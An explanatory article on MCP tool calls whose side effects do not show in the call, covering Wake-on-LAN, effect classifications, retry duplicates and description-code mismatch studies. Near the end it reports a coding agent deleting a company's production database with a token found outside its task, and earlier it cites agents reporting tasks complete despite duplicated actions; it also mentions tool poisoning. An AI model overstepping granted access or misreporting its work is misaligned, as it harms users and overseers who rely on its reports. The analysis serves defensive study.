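# AI agents' tool calls whose real-world effects do not show in the call

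## How an agent's tool call reaches the outside world

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools and acting on their results. A tool is a function in another program that lets the model do things it cannot do by writing text, such as reading a database, sending an email or switching on a lamp. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol released in November 2024, to discover and call tools that separate programs offer. Third parties write many of these programs. Some of the tools start machines, switch appliances on or off, or launch services, and a person who reads only the tool's name and the call's arguments cannot tell what will happen afterwards.

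### From the tool listing to the handler and back

MCP divides the work between two programs, a client and a server. The client is the application that runs the agent, such as a coding assistant. It passes the agent's calls to the server, and it can stop a call or ask the user first. The server offers the tools and carries out the calls. It may run on the user's computer or on someone else's.

Cloudflare's *Tools*, a guide for server developers, describes a tool as having a name, a description, an input schema (a formal statement of which arguments the tool accepts and their types) and a handler, the code that runs when a call arrives. The server publishes a tool definition, which contains the name, description, schema and sometimes annotations (optional hints about how the tool behaves). The definition format in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the specification, has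 no field for the handler's code, so the client of a remote server normally cannot inspect that code.

A call begins with a listing. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server answers with its tool definitions. One published server, a collection of network utilities, offers a tool named `wake_on_lan`, which switches on a sleeping computer over the network. Glama's *wake_on_lan*, an entry in a directory of MCP servers, reproduces the tool's description and its code. In the protocol's format the definition comes out roughly like this:

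```json
{
  "name": "wake_on_lan",
  "description": "Send a Wake-on-LAN magic packet to a MAC address.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "mac": { "type": "string" },
      "broadcast": { "type": "string", "default": "255.255.255.255" }
    },
    "required": ["mac"]
  }
}
```

The `wake_on_lan` tool has no annotations, and its description is a single nine-word sentence. The client places the tool's definition in the model's context, and the model can then choose the tool by itself, based on the user's request and whatever else is in context. Cloudflare advises developers that the model reads a tool's description to decide whether and when to call it.

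Suppose a user asks the agent to fetch a file from an office workstation, and the workstation does not respond. The agent picks `wake_on_lan`, and the client sends this message:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "wake_on_lan",
    "arguments": { "mac": "11:22:33:44:55:66" }
  }
}
```

A real request also carries the protocol version, some details about the client, and possibly the caller's credentials. The server receives a tool name and an address, but not the conversation, the user's request, or the agent's reason for making the call.

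The server checks the arguments against the schema and runs the handler. In this case the handler is a few lines long. It passes the address to a function from a public software library, the function sends the packet, and the handler returns a small record with the address and the entry `"sent": true`. The server wraps the record in a result, the client gives the result to the model, and the loop goes on. If the library raises an error, the handler returns the error text in the same kind of record. (MCP has a flag, `isError`, for calls that fail, but this handler does not set it.)

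### Where a check can sit

Someone can stop a harmful call at the client, the server or the device, and different information is available at each.

The client has the most context. Before the call has any effect, the client has the conversation, the user's instructions, the tool definition and the exact arguments, but not the handler's code or the device's current state. The specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call at this point, usually through an approval prompt.

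The server, by contrast, has the handler, any caller credentials, and often the stored data needed to interpret an identifier, such as the list of appliances to which a number refers. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate all inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls, but most of its guidance for clients is only a recommendation. A server can also pause a call by returning a request for more input, such as a confirmation, instead of a result. The client then repeats the call with the user's answer attached. In Model Context Protocol's (2026) announcement of the current version, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase says this can be used to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it and to confirm a query that would delete data.

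Some organisations put a gateway, a program that filters traffic, between client and server. Under the current version, every call over HTTP carries the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can allow or refuse calls by name without parsing the message. Arguments appear in the headers only if the server's developer has marked them for it. A gateway that reads only the headers could therefore block `wake_on_lan` altogether, but it could not allow calls for one machine and refuse them for another unless the developer had marked `mac`.

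The device is the last part of the chain, and it can hold information that no other part has. A computer has its own queue of jobs, and a heater may have a temperature sensor or a timer. The device usually has no record of who started the call or why. Whether it can reject a command depends on how its maker built it, and it may check very little, as with Wake-on-LAN.

### The Wake-on-LAN packet

Wake-on-LAN was designed to start work on unattended computers. In the early 1990s, energy-saving rules encouraged putting office computers to sleep soon after their users left, but IT departments wanted to back them up and update them at night. *Magic Packet Technology* (1995), a white paper by the chip maker AMD, describes the solution the company developed with Hewlett-Packard. The network card stays powered while the rest of the computer sleeps. It scans incoming traffic for a particular pattern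 and, when it finds one, signals the power-management circuit to start the machine.

The 102-byte pattern, or "magic packet", consists of six bytes with the value 255 followed by sixteen repetitions of the target's MAC address, the six-byte hardware number of its network card. The packet contains no command and no description of what the computer should do once it is awake.

A sleeping network card transmits nothing, so it cannot respond when a router tries to look up its address, and the router then discards the packet. Senders therefore broadcast the packet to every device on the local network, and only the card whose address matches reacts. This is why the tool's schema defaults to 255.255.255.255, the general broadcast address. Engineers at IBM proposed reaching a computer on another network with a broadcast that routers forward to the target's part of the network. AMD observed that such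 a broadcast could wake any station in the world, as long as the routers along the path let it through.

The basic pattern does not identify the sender. AMD's *Magic Packet Events* (2026), from the manual of a current chip, lists the conditions for a wake-up: the feature is on, the frame has the right address and no errors, and the pattern is present. Anyone who has the MAC address and can get a packet onto the network can wake the machine. The pattern can also include a password, which Wireshark's *WakeOnLAN (WOL)* describes as a field of four or six bytes after the addresses. In Texas Instruments' *DP83869HM* (2018), the data sheet of a network chip, the pattern includes the password only if the device's security setting is on. The `wake_on_lan` tool has no password parameter, so it presumably works only on machines that do not require a password.

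The computer sends no reply either. Home Assistant's *Wake on LAN*, the documentation of a widely used home-automation program, warns that its wake button cannot monitor whether the computer received the packet and started. Checking requires contacting the computer separately, for example with a ping. The entry `"sent": true` in the tool's result therefore means only that the library sent a packet without an error, and the computer may still be off or even unplugged. The documentation adds that there is no universal way to turn a computer off remotely, so the tool has no natural counterpart to undo the call.

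Glama rates the tool's description five out of five for stating its purpose and two out of five for disclosing its behaviour. Among other omissions, Glama fairly points out that the description doesn't tell the sender to expect no response or mention that some networks need a different broadcast address. Glama doesn't list the omission of what the computer does after it wakes, which the developer of a general-purpose network tool could hardly have described because it differs from one computer to the next.

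### Three example calls

Three calls, to the tools `wake_on_lan`, `activate_scene` and `trigger_webhook`, can serve as test cases for any safety measure. The first tool is real, but the circumstances in this example are invented. The other two tools are invented, although home-automation systems and software companies use very similar functions. A scene is a stored group of settings that a home-automation system applies together, such as dimmed lights and closed blinds. A webhook is a web address that starts an action on another system when it receives a request.

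| Call | Description in the listing | What the handler does | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| `wake_on_lan(mac)` (real tool, invented circumstances) | Send a Wake-on-LAN magic packet to a MAC address. | Broadcasts the packet | An office workstation wakes and resumes a queued job, which overwrites files on a shared drive |
| `activate_scene(scene_id)` (invented) | Activate a scene. | Passes the scene number to the home-automation system | An electric heater turns on in an empty room |
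| `trigger_webhook(hook_id)` (invented) | Trigger a webhook. | Sends a request to the stored web address | A production deployment begins, which replaces the software that customers are using with a new version |

All three handlers work as described and report success. There is no attacker, and no software malfunctions. The agent has an ordinary reason for each call: it needs a file from the workstation, the user has asked it to get the house ready for the evening, or it is testing whether a webhook works. The user has not asked for the overwritten files, the heater or the deployment.

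### How common acting tools are

There is no public count of the calls that agents make. The closest available count is of the tools themselves. In *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) collected MCP servers from the code-hosting site GitHub and from Smithery, a registry of servers. Filtering reduced 73,338 candidate servers to 19,388, which contained 177,436 tools. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools directly change something outside the agent, from editing a file to steering a drone. To check the sorting, fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning labelled samples of 100 items each, and they agreed with the model in 81% of cases.

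Action tools made up 36% of the published tools, but their share of usage rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer. Tools for physical equipment, a separate category in the study, did not drive the trend. The figures therefore support the claim that agents increasingly have the means to change things, but they are much weaker evidence about heaters and sleeping workstations.

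The study measures usage by downloads. Stein could match 3,854 of the servers to download counts from the two main public package registries. A download shows that somebody installed a server, but not whether an agent ever called it. The calculation also treats one installation as one use of every tool on the server, so a developer who installs a server only to read data adds to the count for its action tools. Servers that run remotely need no download, so they are left out. Stein cautions that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. On one of the registries, 13 servers account for 79% of downloads, so a wrong label on one of them could noticeably shift the result.

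Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled each tool using its name, description and input schema, with a summary of the server's documentation for context. A client has about the same information when it decides whether to let a call through. This information is enough, at least most of the time, to distinguish read-only tools from tools that act. It would not have been enough to distinguish a webhook that posts a chat message from one that starts a production deployment, because both can have the same definition.

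## What a side effect is and what makes one serious

A side effect is any change that a tool call makes outside the agent's own context, whether to data, services, people or physical things. The result that every call adds to that context does not count. As is usual in programming, the term covers intended changes as well as unintended ones. If an agent calls `wake_on_lan` to wake a workstation, the workstation waking up is a side effect even though it is the purpose of the call. If a queued job then runs and overwrites files on a shared drive, that is also a side effect.

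Taken literally, the definition covers almost every call, because most servers keep records. MDN's *Idempotent*, a glossary entry for web developers, gives the example of a server that logs the time of each request. Web standards exclude such effects by considering only what the client intended, so a request for a page still counts as read-only if the server logs it. That works well for log entries, which rarely matter to anyone, but it would wrongly exclude the overwritten files, the heater and the deployment in the three example calls, because the user did not intend those either.

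### Errors, harms and breaches

An error is a report that a call failed. Model Context Protocol's *Errors* describes two kinds. The model receives a tool error as an ordinary result with the flag `isError: true`, so it can react, but it never sees a protocol error. An agent can't tell from either kind whether the call changed anything. If a payment service charges a card and then crashes before it replies, the agent receives an error even though the customer has paid. Conversely, `wake_on_lan` reports success even if the computer it is meant to wake is unplugged.

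A harm is a change that leaves someone worse off. Most side effects harm nobody, and whether a side effect is harmful often depends on circumstances outside the call. For example, turning on a heater wastes electricity if the room is empty but is welcome if someone is sitting there in the cold.

A security breach occurs when someone gains access or powers that they should not have. It can happen without a side effect. For example, a thief who copies a customer database with read-only queries may change nothing. Side effects can also do harm without a breach. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent that books a trip on a budget of 1,500 euros. To save time, it books a flight for 900 euros and a hotel for 700 euros in parallel. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget, so the agent abandons the trip. It cancels the hotel,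 but the flight is non-refundable, and the user loses 900 euros. No tool returned an error, the agent had permission to book, and nobody gained improper access.

### Five properties that people run together

It is tempting to sort tools into safe ones and dangerous ones. That hides at least five separate properties:

- A call changes state if it leaves something outside the agent's context different from before.
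- It destroys something if it removes or overwrites what was already there.
- It is idempotent if repeating it with the same arguments leaves the same state as making it once.
- It is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state afterwards.
- It reaches outsiders if people or systems beyond the user and the user's own equipment receive something from it or feel its effects.

Any two of these can come apart. Each call in the table below looks worrying by one property and harmless by another.

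| The call | But it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| changes state | destroys nothing | Creating a calendar event |
| changes state | is idempotent | Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees |
| changes state | is reversible | Dimming a lamp |
| changes state | reaches no outsiders | Saving a private note |
| destroys something | is idempotent | Deleting a database record by its number |
| destroys something | is reversible | Deleting a file that a backup still holds |
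| destroys something | reaches no outsiders | Overwriting a private note |
| is irreversible | is idempotent | Erasing the only copy of a photo |
| reaches outsiders | is idempotent | Cancelling an order at a shop |
| reaches outsiders | is reversible | Reserving a hotel room with free cancellation |

A tool call that destroys nothing can still have effects that matter. MDN points out that three identical requests to add a row to a database add three rows. Nobody can take back an email once it is sent. A web search changes nothing the user cares about, but it sends their query to another company.

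MCP's annotations cover four of the five properties but not reversibility, which arguably matters most once something has gone wrong. A post about the annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists hints for whether a tool is read-only, destructive, idempotent or "open-world", meaning that it deals with external entities. The post acknowledges that "external" might mean anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the local machine.

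An idempotent call can still do harm the first time, because idempotence concerns only repetition. The definition also assumes that nothing else happens between the two calls. Suppose an agent deletes a file called `report.txt`, a colleague saves a new file under the same name, and the agent repeats the deletion. The colleague's work is gone, even though deletion is idempotent. Trofimov and Novikov make this point in terms of commutativity, which means that two operations give the same result in either order. Deletion does not commute with other changes to the same thing. Additions to a counter do commute, but they are not idempotent, since repeating one changes the total.

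### Four effect types

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, reduce these distinctions to four types of effect. They assigned one type to every tool in the simulated office and simulated online shop they built to train and test small language models. Each type implies a rule for how the agent should act.

| Type | What the call does | Examples | Rule for the agent |
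|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes a result from its arguments alone | Working out the date of "next Friday" | Skip the call if the answer is already known |
| Read | Looks at stored data without changing it | Finding events, listing emails | Don't repeat it unless something has changed in between |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Creating or moving an event, adding an item to a cart | Read the current state first |
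| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Deleting an event, sending an email, paying for an order | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

Kovalenko and Redchych distinguish write actions from destructive ones by their consequences rather than their mechanism. They count sending an email as destructive because the recipients have read it, even though sending it only adds a message to a mailbox. In the Model Context Protocol's reference for developers, however, a tool that is not destructive "performs only additive updates". By that definition, the developer of an email tool could honestly declare it non-destructive.

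Drawing the line by consequence is better for deciding when to ask the user, since people mind an unwanted email to a client at least as much as a deleted draft. However, one type then covers deleting data, contacting people and spending money. Each tool also has a separate declaration of whether it is idempotent. Moving an event is an idempotent write, while creating one is not idempotent because repeating it makes a duplicate. Cancelling an order is destructive and idempotent, and sending an email is destructive but not idempotent.

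With both declarations, a program can check a finished record of calls without human judgement. Kovalenko and Redchych call a record "effect-safe" if every destructive call follows a proposal that the user confirmed, no non-idempotent write occurs twice, and every write follows a read of the thing it changes. The check relies on accurate declarations. In a simulated world, the researchers write all the tools and decide what each one can affect, but the developer of `trigger_webhook` does not know which of the four types a particular `hook_id` will be.

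### When the outcome is unknown

Effect types describe one call at a time, but a task usually takes several calls, and some of them may fail partway. To describe whole tasks, Trofimov and Novikov use what they call an effect history. It records three things separately:

- what happened in the world, including each attempt, each effect and each later action meant to cancel an effect;
- what the client observed about each attempt, which is "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown";
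- how the task ended, either completed ("committed") or abandoned ("aborted").

An attempt is one call, and a logical operation is what the agent means to do, such as paying a particular invoice, so a retry is another attempt at the same operation. An effect survives if it happened and nothing later neutralised it. In this model, a task has gone well if the surviving effects fit the way the task ended. The task in the trip example did not go well, because it was abandoned but the flight booking survived.

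The distinction between what happened and what the client observed matters because "unknown" describes only the client's evidence. In Trofimov and Novikov's invoice example, the agent calls `pay_invoice` and the payment goes through, but the acknowledgment never arrives, so the client records the outcome as unknown. The agent calls `pay_invoice` again and a second payment goes through. One operation has now had two effects, which they call a duplicated effect.

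Retrying was risky, but so were the alternatives. If the agent assumes that the first payment worked and carries on, the invoice may remain unpaid. If it asks for a refund, it may receive money that it never paid. If it abandons the task without asking for a refund, it may leave in place a payment that nobody wants. Waiting avoids all four mistakes but leaves the task unfinished, and an unreliable network cannot guarantee that the answer will arrive by any particular time.

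Databases face the same problem, but the participants run a recovery procedure that eventually settles every uncertain outcome. A third-party tool usually doesn't take part in such a procedure, so its developer has to build a solution into the tool. The developer can offer a way to look up a payment's status, make repeated requests harmless, or provide a refund function that first checks whether the payment happened.

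Trofimov and Novikov list eight such anomalies. Three come from unknown outcomes: the duplicated payment, the missing payment and the unfounded refund. Three more come from the order of steps within a task. One is a leftover like the flight. In the other two, an agent may send a job offer before seeking approval, which is then denied, or send invitations naming a meeting room and then cancel the room's reservation. The last two involve other parties. Two agents may publish incompatible updates to the same file, each unaware of the other, or an outsider may react to something that the agent later withdraws.

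In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent sends an offer to a supplier, and the supplier acts on it, perhaps by buying materials. The agent then withdraws the offer, which cancels it but doesn't reverse the supplier's purchase. Trofimov and Novikov call this phantom compensation. The agent has no call to undo because the supplier, not the agent, bought the materials. The only reliable protection is to control when outsiders can see an effect, but this is sometimes impossible. For example, an agent negotiating for a user can't learn how the other side will react without making an offer.

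This weakens the notion of a reversible call. Whether someone can undo an effect depends partly on who has already noticed it, and may change within minutes.

The catalogue's creators acknowledge that they offer no formal proof it is complete and that it leaves out planning mistakes, such as booking the wrong city, as well as security violations and tools with false declarations. The model also has no category for an unwanted consequence of a step that went as planned, which matters for the three example calls. If the agent wakes the workstation, fetches its file and completes the task, none of the eight anomalies has occurred, even though the queued job has overwritten the shared files. This is because the model tests whether effects fit the task's outcome.

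### How often agents repeat a write

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how agents behave when an outcome is unknown. Six simulated services handled social media posts, payments, support tickets, email, a database and software deployments. Li gave nine recent models ordinary office tasks, such as announcing a release or charging several customers, and told them that every action should happen exactly once. The simulator then disrupted one chosen call in a controlled way. A program, rather than a model, judged the result by comparing it with a complete record of what the services had done. Some of the 25,930 runs took place in three widely used agent programs, but this made little difference to the results.

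The results depend heavily on the kind of fault:

- If the service carried out the request but its reply got lost, the six frontier models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs. They checked whether the first attempt had worked before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18% of runs.
- If the request was still on its way when the client gave up waiting, the same frontier models duplicated the action in 56% of runs.
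- If the network delivered a single request twice, they ended up with a duplicate in 74% of runs.

The 74% reflects the services more than the models. The agent makes one call and receives one success message, so nothing prompts it to investigate, and eight of the nine models scored 74% or 75%. The 56% is more revealing because the failures come from careful behaviour. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish an announcement on LinkedIn and the call timed out. It checked the recent posts, did not find the announcement, published it again and reported the task as completed. Ninety seconds after the first attempt, the original request arrived and the announcement appeared a second time. In the same situation, GPT-6 Astra referred the question to a human operator and avoided the duplicate.

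Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this. Suppose a write times out at time *t*. In one case, the service never carries it out. In another, it does so after a delay *δ*. An agent that always finishes the job in the first case must resend the request within some time *T*. Until the delayed request takes effect and becomes visible, every check returns the same result in both cases, so the agent behaves the same way. If *δ* is longer than *T* plus the lag before new entries show up in a check, the agent also resends in the second case, and the action happens twice.

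If the service guarantees a maximum delay, the agent can wait that long and then check. Waiting is a much worse option when delays vary widely. With delays between 40 seconds and two hours, a policy of waiting an hour avoided both omissions and duplicates in 84% of runs and took about 50 simulated minutes per task.

An idempotency key, an identifier that the client attaches to an operation, works better. The service carries out the operation for each key at most once, however many copies of the request arrive. Li let agents attach a key to any write in the simulation and changed nothing else. The overall rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%, because the agents attached keys in 98% of runs without being told to. Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a key.

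In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so a person reading the report would have had no reason to look for the duplicate. The agents showed no sign of taking more care with irreversible actions. After an ambiguous fault, they repeated emails and comments without checking in 9.6% of runs, compared with 6.3% for writes that someone could undo, a difference small enough to be chance. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, which seems right, since the customer was without the money in the meantime.

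These percentages apply only to runs in which Li deliberately caused a fault, and runs without faults produced no duplicates, so the percentages do not measure how often agents duplicate actions in daily use. They may be too low in one respect, because removing the sentence that asked for every action to happen exactly once raised duplicates from 12% to 22% on the faults that a check can resolve.

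Preventing duplicates does not solve every problem. In the experiments of *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), a system that kept a record of past calls and used idempotent services suppressed duplicates, but after a crash it could not establish what had happened without a separate step to compare records. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) identifies a larger gap. An agent recovering from a failure can write the wrong thing or delete something on its first attempt, and protection against repeats will not catch that. The paper proposes comparing the resulting state with the task, but its experiments did not test this.

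### Classifying the three example calls

All three example calls cause damage the first time they run, without a network fault or a retry. They rate as follows on the five properties.

| Property | `wake_on_lan` | `activate_scene` | `trigger_webhook` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes state | Yes, the workstation wakes | Yes, the heater turns on | Yes, a deployment begins |
| Destroys something | Waking destroys nothing, but the queued job overwrites files | Only the previous settings, unless the heater starts a fire | It replaces the version that customers are using |
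| Idempotent | Yes, while the workstation stays awake | Yes, if the scene stores fixed settings | Probably not, since each request may start another deployment |
| Reversible | Someone can shut the workstation down, but the files come back only from a backup | Someone can switch the heater off, but the electricity is gone | The company can restore the old version, but not undo what customers experienced |
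| Reaches outsiders | Yes, colleagues who share the drive | No, unless the heat damages a neighbour's home | Yes, the customers |

The webhook is the easiest to recognise as serious once its destination is known. It reaches customers, so it is destructive by Kovalenko and Redchych's criterion, even if the company can restore the old version within minutes. The scene is harder to classify. Switching on a heater is an ordinary write because someone can switch it off again, but this assumes that a person or a timer will do so before anything overheats.

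`wake_on_lan` looks the mildest of the three. Waking a computer deletes nothing, and anyone at the desk can shut it down again. Sending a second packet to a computer that is already awake changes nothing further, so a client can safely repeat the call. A developer who considered only the packet could reasonably classify the tool as a non-destructive, idempotent write.

The queued job has none of these properties. It overwrites files that other people use, and if there is no backup, the old versions cannot be recovered. An idempotency key would not help, because a single packet is enough to start the job. Shutting the workstation down afterwards would reverse the waking but would not restore the files, so it would be a phantom compensation in Trofimov and Novikov's sense, with a computer in place of the supplier.

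## Why the harm cannot be read from the call

A person asked to approve a `wake_on_lan` call sees a tool name and a MAC address. The job that will overwrite the shared files is queued on the workstation, so even a careful reader can't find it in the call. Harm is hidden in other calls for other reasons, and the reason determines who could have supplied the missing information.

### Six ways that harm stays out of sight

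| Why the harm is hidden | Example | Where the missing information is |
|---|---|---|
| The argument is opaque | `activate_scene(7)` turns on a heater, but 7 could just as well be a reading lamp | The home-automation system's list of scenes |
| The name is generic or mild | A tool named `process_files` deletes files | The handler |
| The description omits an effect | A tool for saving code to a file also makes the file executable | The handler |
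| The call sets off other automations | `wake_on_lan` wakes a workstation, which resumes a queued job | The workstation's queue |
| The credential reaches further than the task | A tool for clearing out one project's old files logs in with a token that covers every project | The provider's record of what the token permits |
| The danger depends on the moment | `trigger_webhook` starts a deployment that nobody notices at four in the morning but that interrupts purchases at noon | The live system and its users |

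An opaque argument is an identifier, such as a network address or a smart-home scene number, whose meaning is stored outside the call. That meaning can change while the call stays the same. If someone adds a heater to scene 7 on Tuesday, the agent's call on Wednesday is identical to Monday's but now also controls the heater.

A credential that is too broad does no harm by itself, but it removes a limit that would have stopped a mistake. Suppose the agent passes the wrong project number to the clean-up tool. The call fails if the agent's token covers only the intended project, but with the same arguments and a token for all projects, the deletion goes ahead.

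Several of these reasons can apply to one call. For `trigger_webhook`, the name is generic, the `hook_id` is opaque, another system runs the deployment, and how much damage it does depends on the time of day.

Seeing the handler's code would help only with generic names and omitted effects. All three example calls have short handlers that pass an identifier to another system, so a programmer could read every line without learning about the overwritten files, the heater or the deployment.

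### Honest omission and deception

None of the six requires an attacker. Developers leave effects out of a tool's description in good faith, often because the code has changed and nobody has updated the description. Sometimes the developer has no way to know the effect. Better documentation would fix the outdated descriptions, but it couldn't list in advance the jobs waiting on a stranger's workstation.

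Deception requires a developer who knows about an effect and hides it, for example by publishing harmful code under a harmless description or by changing a tool's definition after the user has approved it. The description and code alone often don't show whether the developer meant to deceive. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a tool for placing orders on a financial exchange whose description promised that the user would have to approve each order first, but whose code submitted the order directly. The developer may have planned an approval prompt and never written it, or may have meant the promise to put users off their guard. The researchers avoid attributing malice to individual developers.

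Attackers can also hide instructions for the model in a tool's description, which is called tool poisoning. This is a separate problem, because a poisoned description may still match what the code does.

Defences that rely on developers' own statements can reduce omissions but offer little protection against deception. An honest developer will probably correct a gap once someone points it out, and would fill in a form about side effects truthfully, but a dishonest developer would lie on the same form.

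### How often descriptions and code disagree

Shi and colleagues measured how common such gaps are. They took an existing collection of servers from several MCP marketplaces and kept those written in Python, the most common language, used in nearly 40% of working servers. This left 2,214 servers with 19,200 tools, of which 2,170 had no description. One plausible reason is that Python's MCP toolkit can generate the description from a comment in the code, and some developers leave the comment out. The comparison covered the other 17,030 tools.

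The definition of a mismatch has two parts. Let *F* stand for a tool's functions and *E* for its effects, with *d* for the description (including the tool's name and schema) and *c* for the code. The description and the code are inconsistent if

*F*(*d*) ≠ *F*(*c*), or *E*(*c*) ⊈ *E*(*d*).

The functions have to match exactly. The effects only have to be included, so a description may warn of effects that never occur but may not leave out any that do. The researchers divide mismatches into seven types, which they illustrate with variations on a file-search tool:

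| Type | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Misclaimed function | Search local files by name | Deletes the named file |
| Overclaimed function | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches only local files |
| Undeclared function | Search local files by name | Also searches cloud storage |
| Ambiguous function | Process local files | Searches local files by name |
| Undeclared use of resources | Search local files by name | Builds an index of the entire disk first |
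| Undeclared change of state | Search local files by name | Also gives every user full access to the folder |
| Undeclared data leak | Search local files by name | Also uploads the search term to a remote server |

The top four types are mismatches of function, and the bottom three are undeclared side effects.

The researchers built DCIChecker, a program that looks for mismatches between a tool's description and its code without running the tool. For each tool, it collects the description, the handler, and any functions in the same project that the handler calls, up to three levels deep. It also lists sensitive operations, such as network requests and file deletions. It then submits all of this to the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice, once with a prompt to look for evidence that the description and code match, and once with a prompt to look for evidence that they don't. If the two answers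 differ, even if only about the type of mismatch, the model receives both explanations and makes a final decision.

Both prompts are needed because the model's answer depends heavily on how the question is worded. On a test set of real tools, the confirming prompt alone caught only 47% of the mismatches. The suspicious prompt caught all of them, but 21% of its reports were false alarms. The two prompts led to different answers on 38% of the tools.

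DCIChecker reported 1,907 inconsistent tools, which is 9.93% of all the tools and 11.20% of those with a description. These tools appeared on 35% of the servers, but 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the cases.

Mismatches of function made up 75.2% of the cases, and undeclared side effects made up 24.8%. That 24.8% is about 470 tools, or just under 3% of all tools with a description.

Neither the 9.93% nor the 24.8% measures harm. Overclaiming was the most common type, at 35.4% of cases, and it may only cause the agent to fail at its task. A tool described as searching both local and cloud files may miss the right file if it searches only local ones, but it changes nothing. Overclaiming becomes dangerous when a tool lacks a safeguard it is described as having, such as approval of exchange orders.

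However, the 24.8% leaves out some hidden effects. DCIChecker counts each tool under one main type, so it may count a tool with both a mismatched function and an undeclared side effect only as a mismatched function. A supposed search tool that deletes files would also count as a mismatched function, though most users would call the deletion a hidden effect.

### What the detector can get wrong

To validate DCIChecker's results, Shi and colleagues randomly sampled 200 tools it had marked as consistent and 200 it had marked as inconsistent. Two of them checked each tool independently, and a senior colleague settled disagreements. They found 8 false alarms and 5 missed mismatches. From this, they calculate that 96% of the mismatches DCIChecker reports are real and that it catches 97% of all mismatches.

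The 97% is probably too high for the whole collection, because tools that DCIChecker flagged made up half of the sample but only about a ninth of the collection. DCIChecker passed 15,123 tools. If it was wrong about 2.5% of them, as in the sample, it missed roughly 380 mismatches. It would then catch about 83% of mismatches, and the true rate would be nearer 13% of described tools than 11%. This estimate is rough because the sample contained only five misses.

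The researchers also ran four existing security scanners on the 197 confirmed mismatches from the sample. The scanners caught between 5 and 50 of them. The comparison favours DCIChecker because its own reports supplied 192 of the 197. Still, the low scores are plausible, since none of the four was designed to compare a description with code.

Several kinds of error follow from the method:

- The program doesn't follow a project's own functions beyond three levels. About 15% of the tools examined reached that limit, although fewer than 5% of the calls at that depth led to more of the project's own code.
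- It doesn't run the tools, so it can miss behaviour that depends on settings or on data available only when the tool runs.
- It has trouble with vagueness. When the researchers tested it on 40 deliberately ambiguous descriptions, it caught 26.
- Its instructions define an undeclared change of state narrowly, as a permanent change by a tool whose description implies that it only reads. A tool that openly makes one change and quietly makes another could slip through, although the program did flag the tool that made saved files executable.

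Even a perfect detector would help little with the three example calls, because their handlers match their descriptions. DCIChecker might fairly flag "Trigger a webhook" as ambiguous, but the flag wouldn't reveal the deployment, which isn't in the code either.

### What three wake-up tools leave out

Accurate descriptions of published wake-up tools can omit a lot. The Glama directory that lists `wake_on_lan` also lists `wake` and `wakeonlan_node`. The `wakeonlan_node` tool is for Proxmox, a system for running virtual machines on a group of physical computers called nodes.

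| Tool | Description | How the caller identifies the machine | Omissions that Glama points out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `wake_on_lan` | Send a Wake-on-LAN magic packet to a MAC address. | MAC address | The computer sends no reply; some networks need a different broadcast address |
| `wake` | Send a Wake-on-LAN magic packet to wake a machine | MAC address or configured device name | The machine may be unreachable or lack Wake-on-LAN; what the tool returns on success; which network the machine must be on |
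| `wakeonlan_node` | Send a Wake-on-LAN magic packet to a node. | Node name | The node must be off but still connected; what form the name takes; the tool is for physical nodes, not virtual machines |

Only the description of `wake` states that a machine will wake up. Readers of the other two have to infer it from the term "Wake-on-LAN".

Glama rates `wake` and `wakeonlan_node` much as it rated `wake_on_lan`. It gives both full marks for purpose, and its criticisms mostly concern whether the agent can use the tool successfully. Glama's general criteria include whether a description discloses side effects, but its notes again don't mention what the machine does once it is running, who else depends on it, or how to switch it off. Leaving out what the machine does could matter for a Proxmox node, which may start several virtual machines when it boots.

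The tools also differ in how readable their arguments are. A device name such as `office-pc` means more to a person than `11:22:33:44:55:66`, so a user asked to approve the call would more easily notice that the agent had picked the wrong machine. But the name alone doesn't show which machine will wake. Someone has to have linked it to a MAC address in the server's settings, and if that link is out of date, the call wakes a different machine. Even when the name is correct, it doesn't show which jobs are queued on the machine.

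These three tools show that developers can publish the same action with different arguments and still leave out the same consequences, but they are too few to establish how wake-up tools in general are described.

### The deletion of PocketOS's database

Even a call with an alarming name can hide the extent of the harm. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion took nine seconds and one call to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. Rental firms lost reservations, and some could not find records for customers who had come to collect their cars.

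Most of what is known about the events before the call comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, whose account appears in Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*. The agent was working on a routine task when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which required an access token, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He said Railway had never warned him that the token could also delete volumes.

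The agent didn't use an MCP tool. It sent a request directly to Railway's programming interface (API), and a Railway employee later published the request with the token removed and the identifier shortened. Its central instruction was:

```graphql
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

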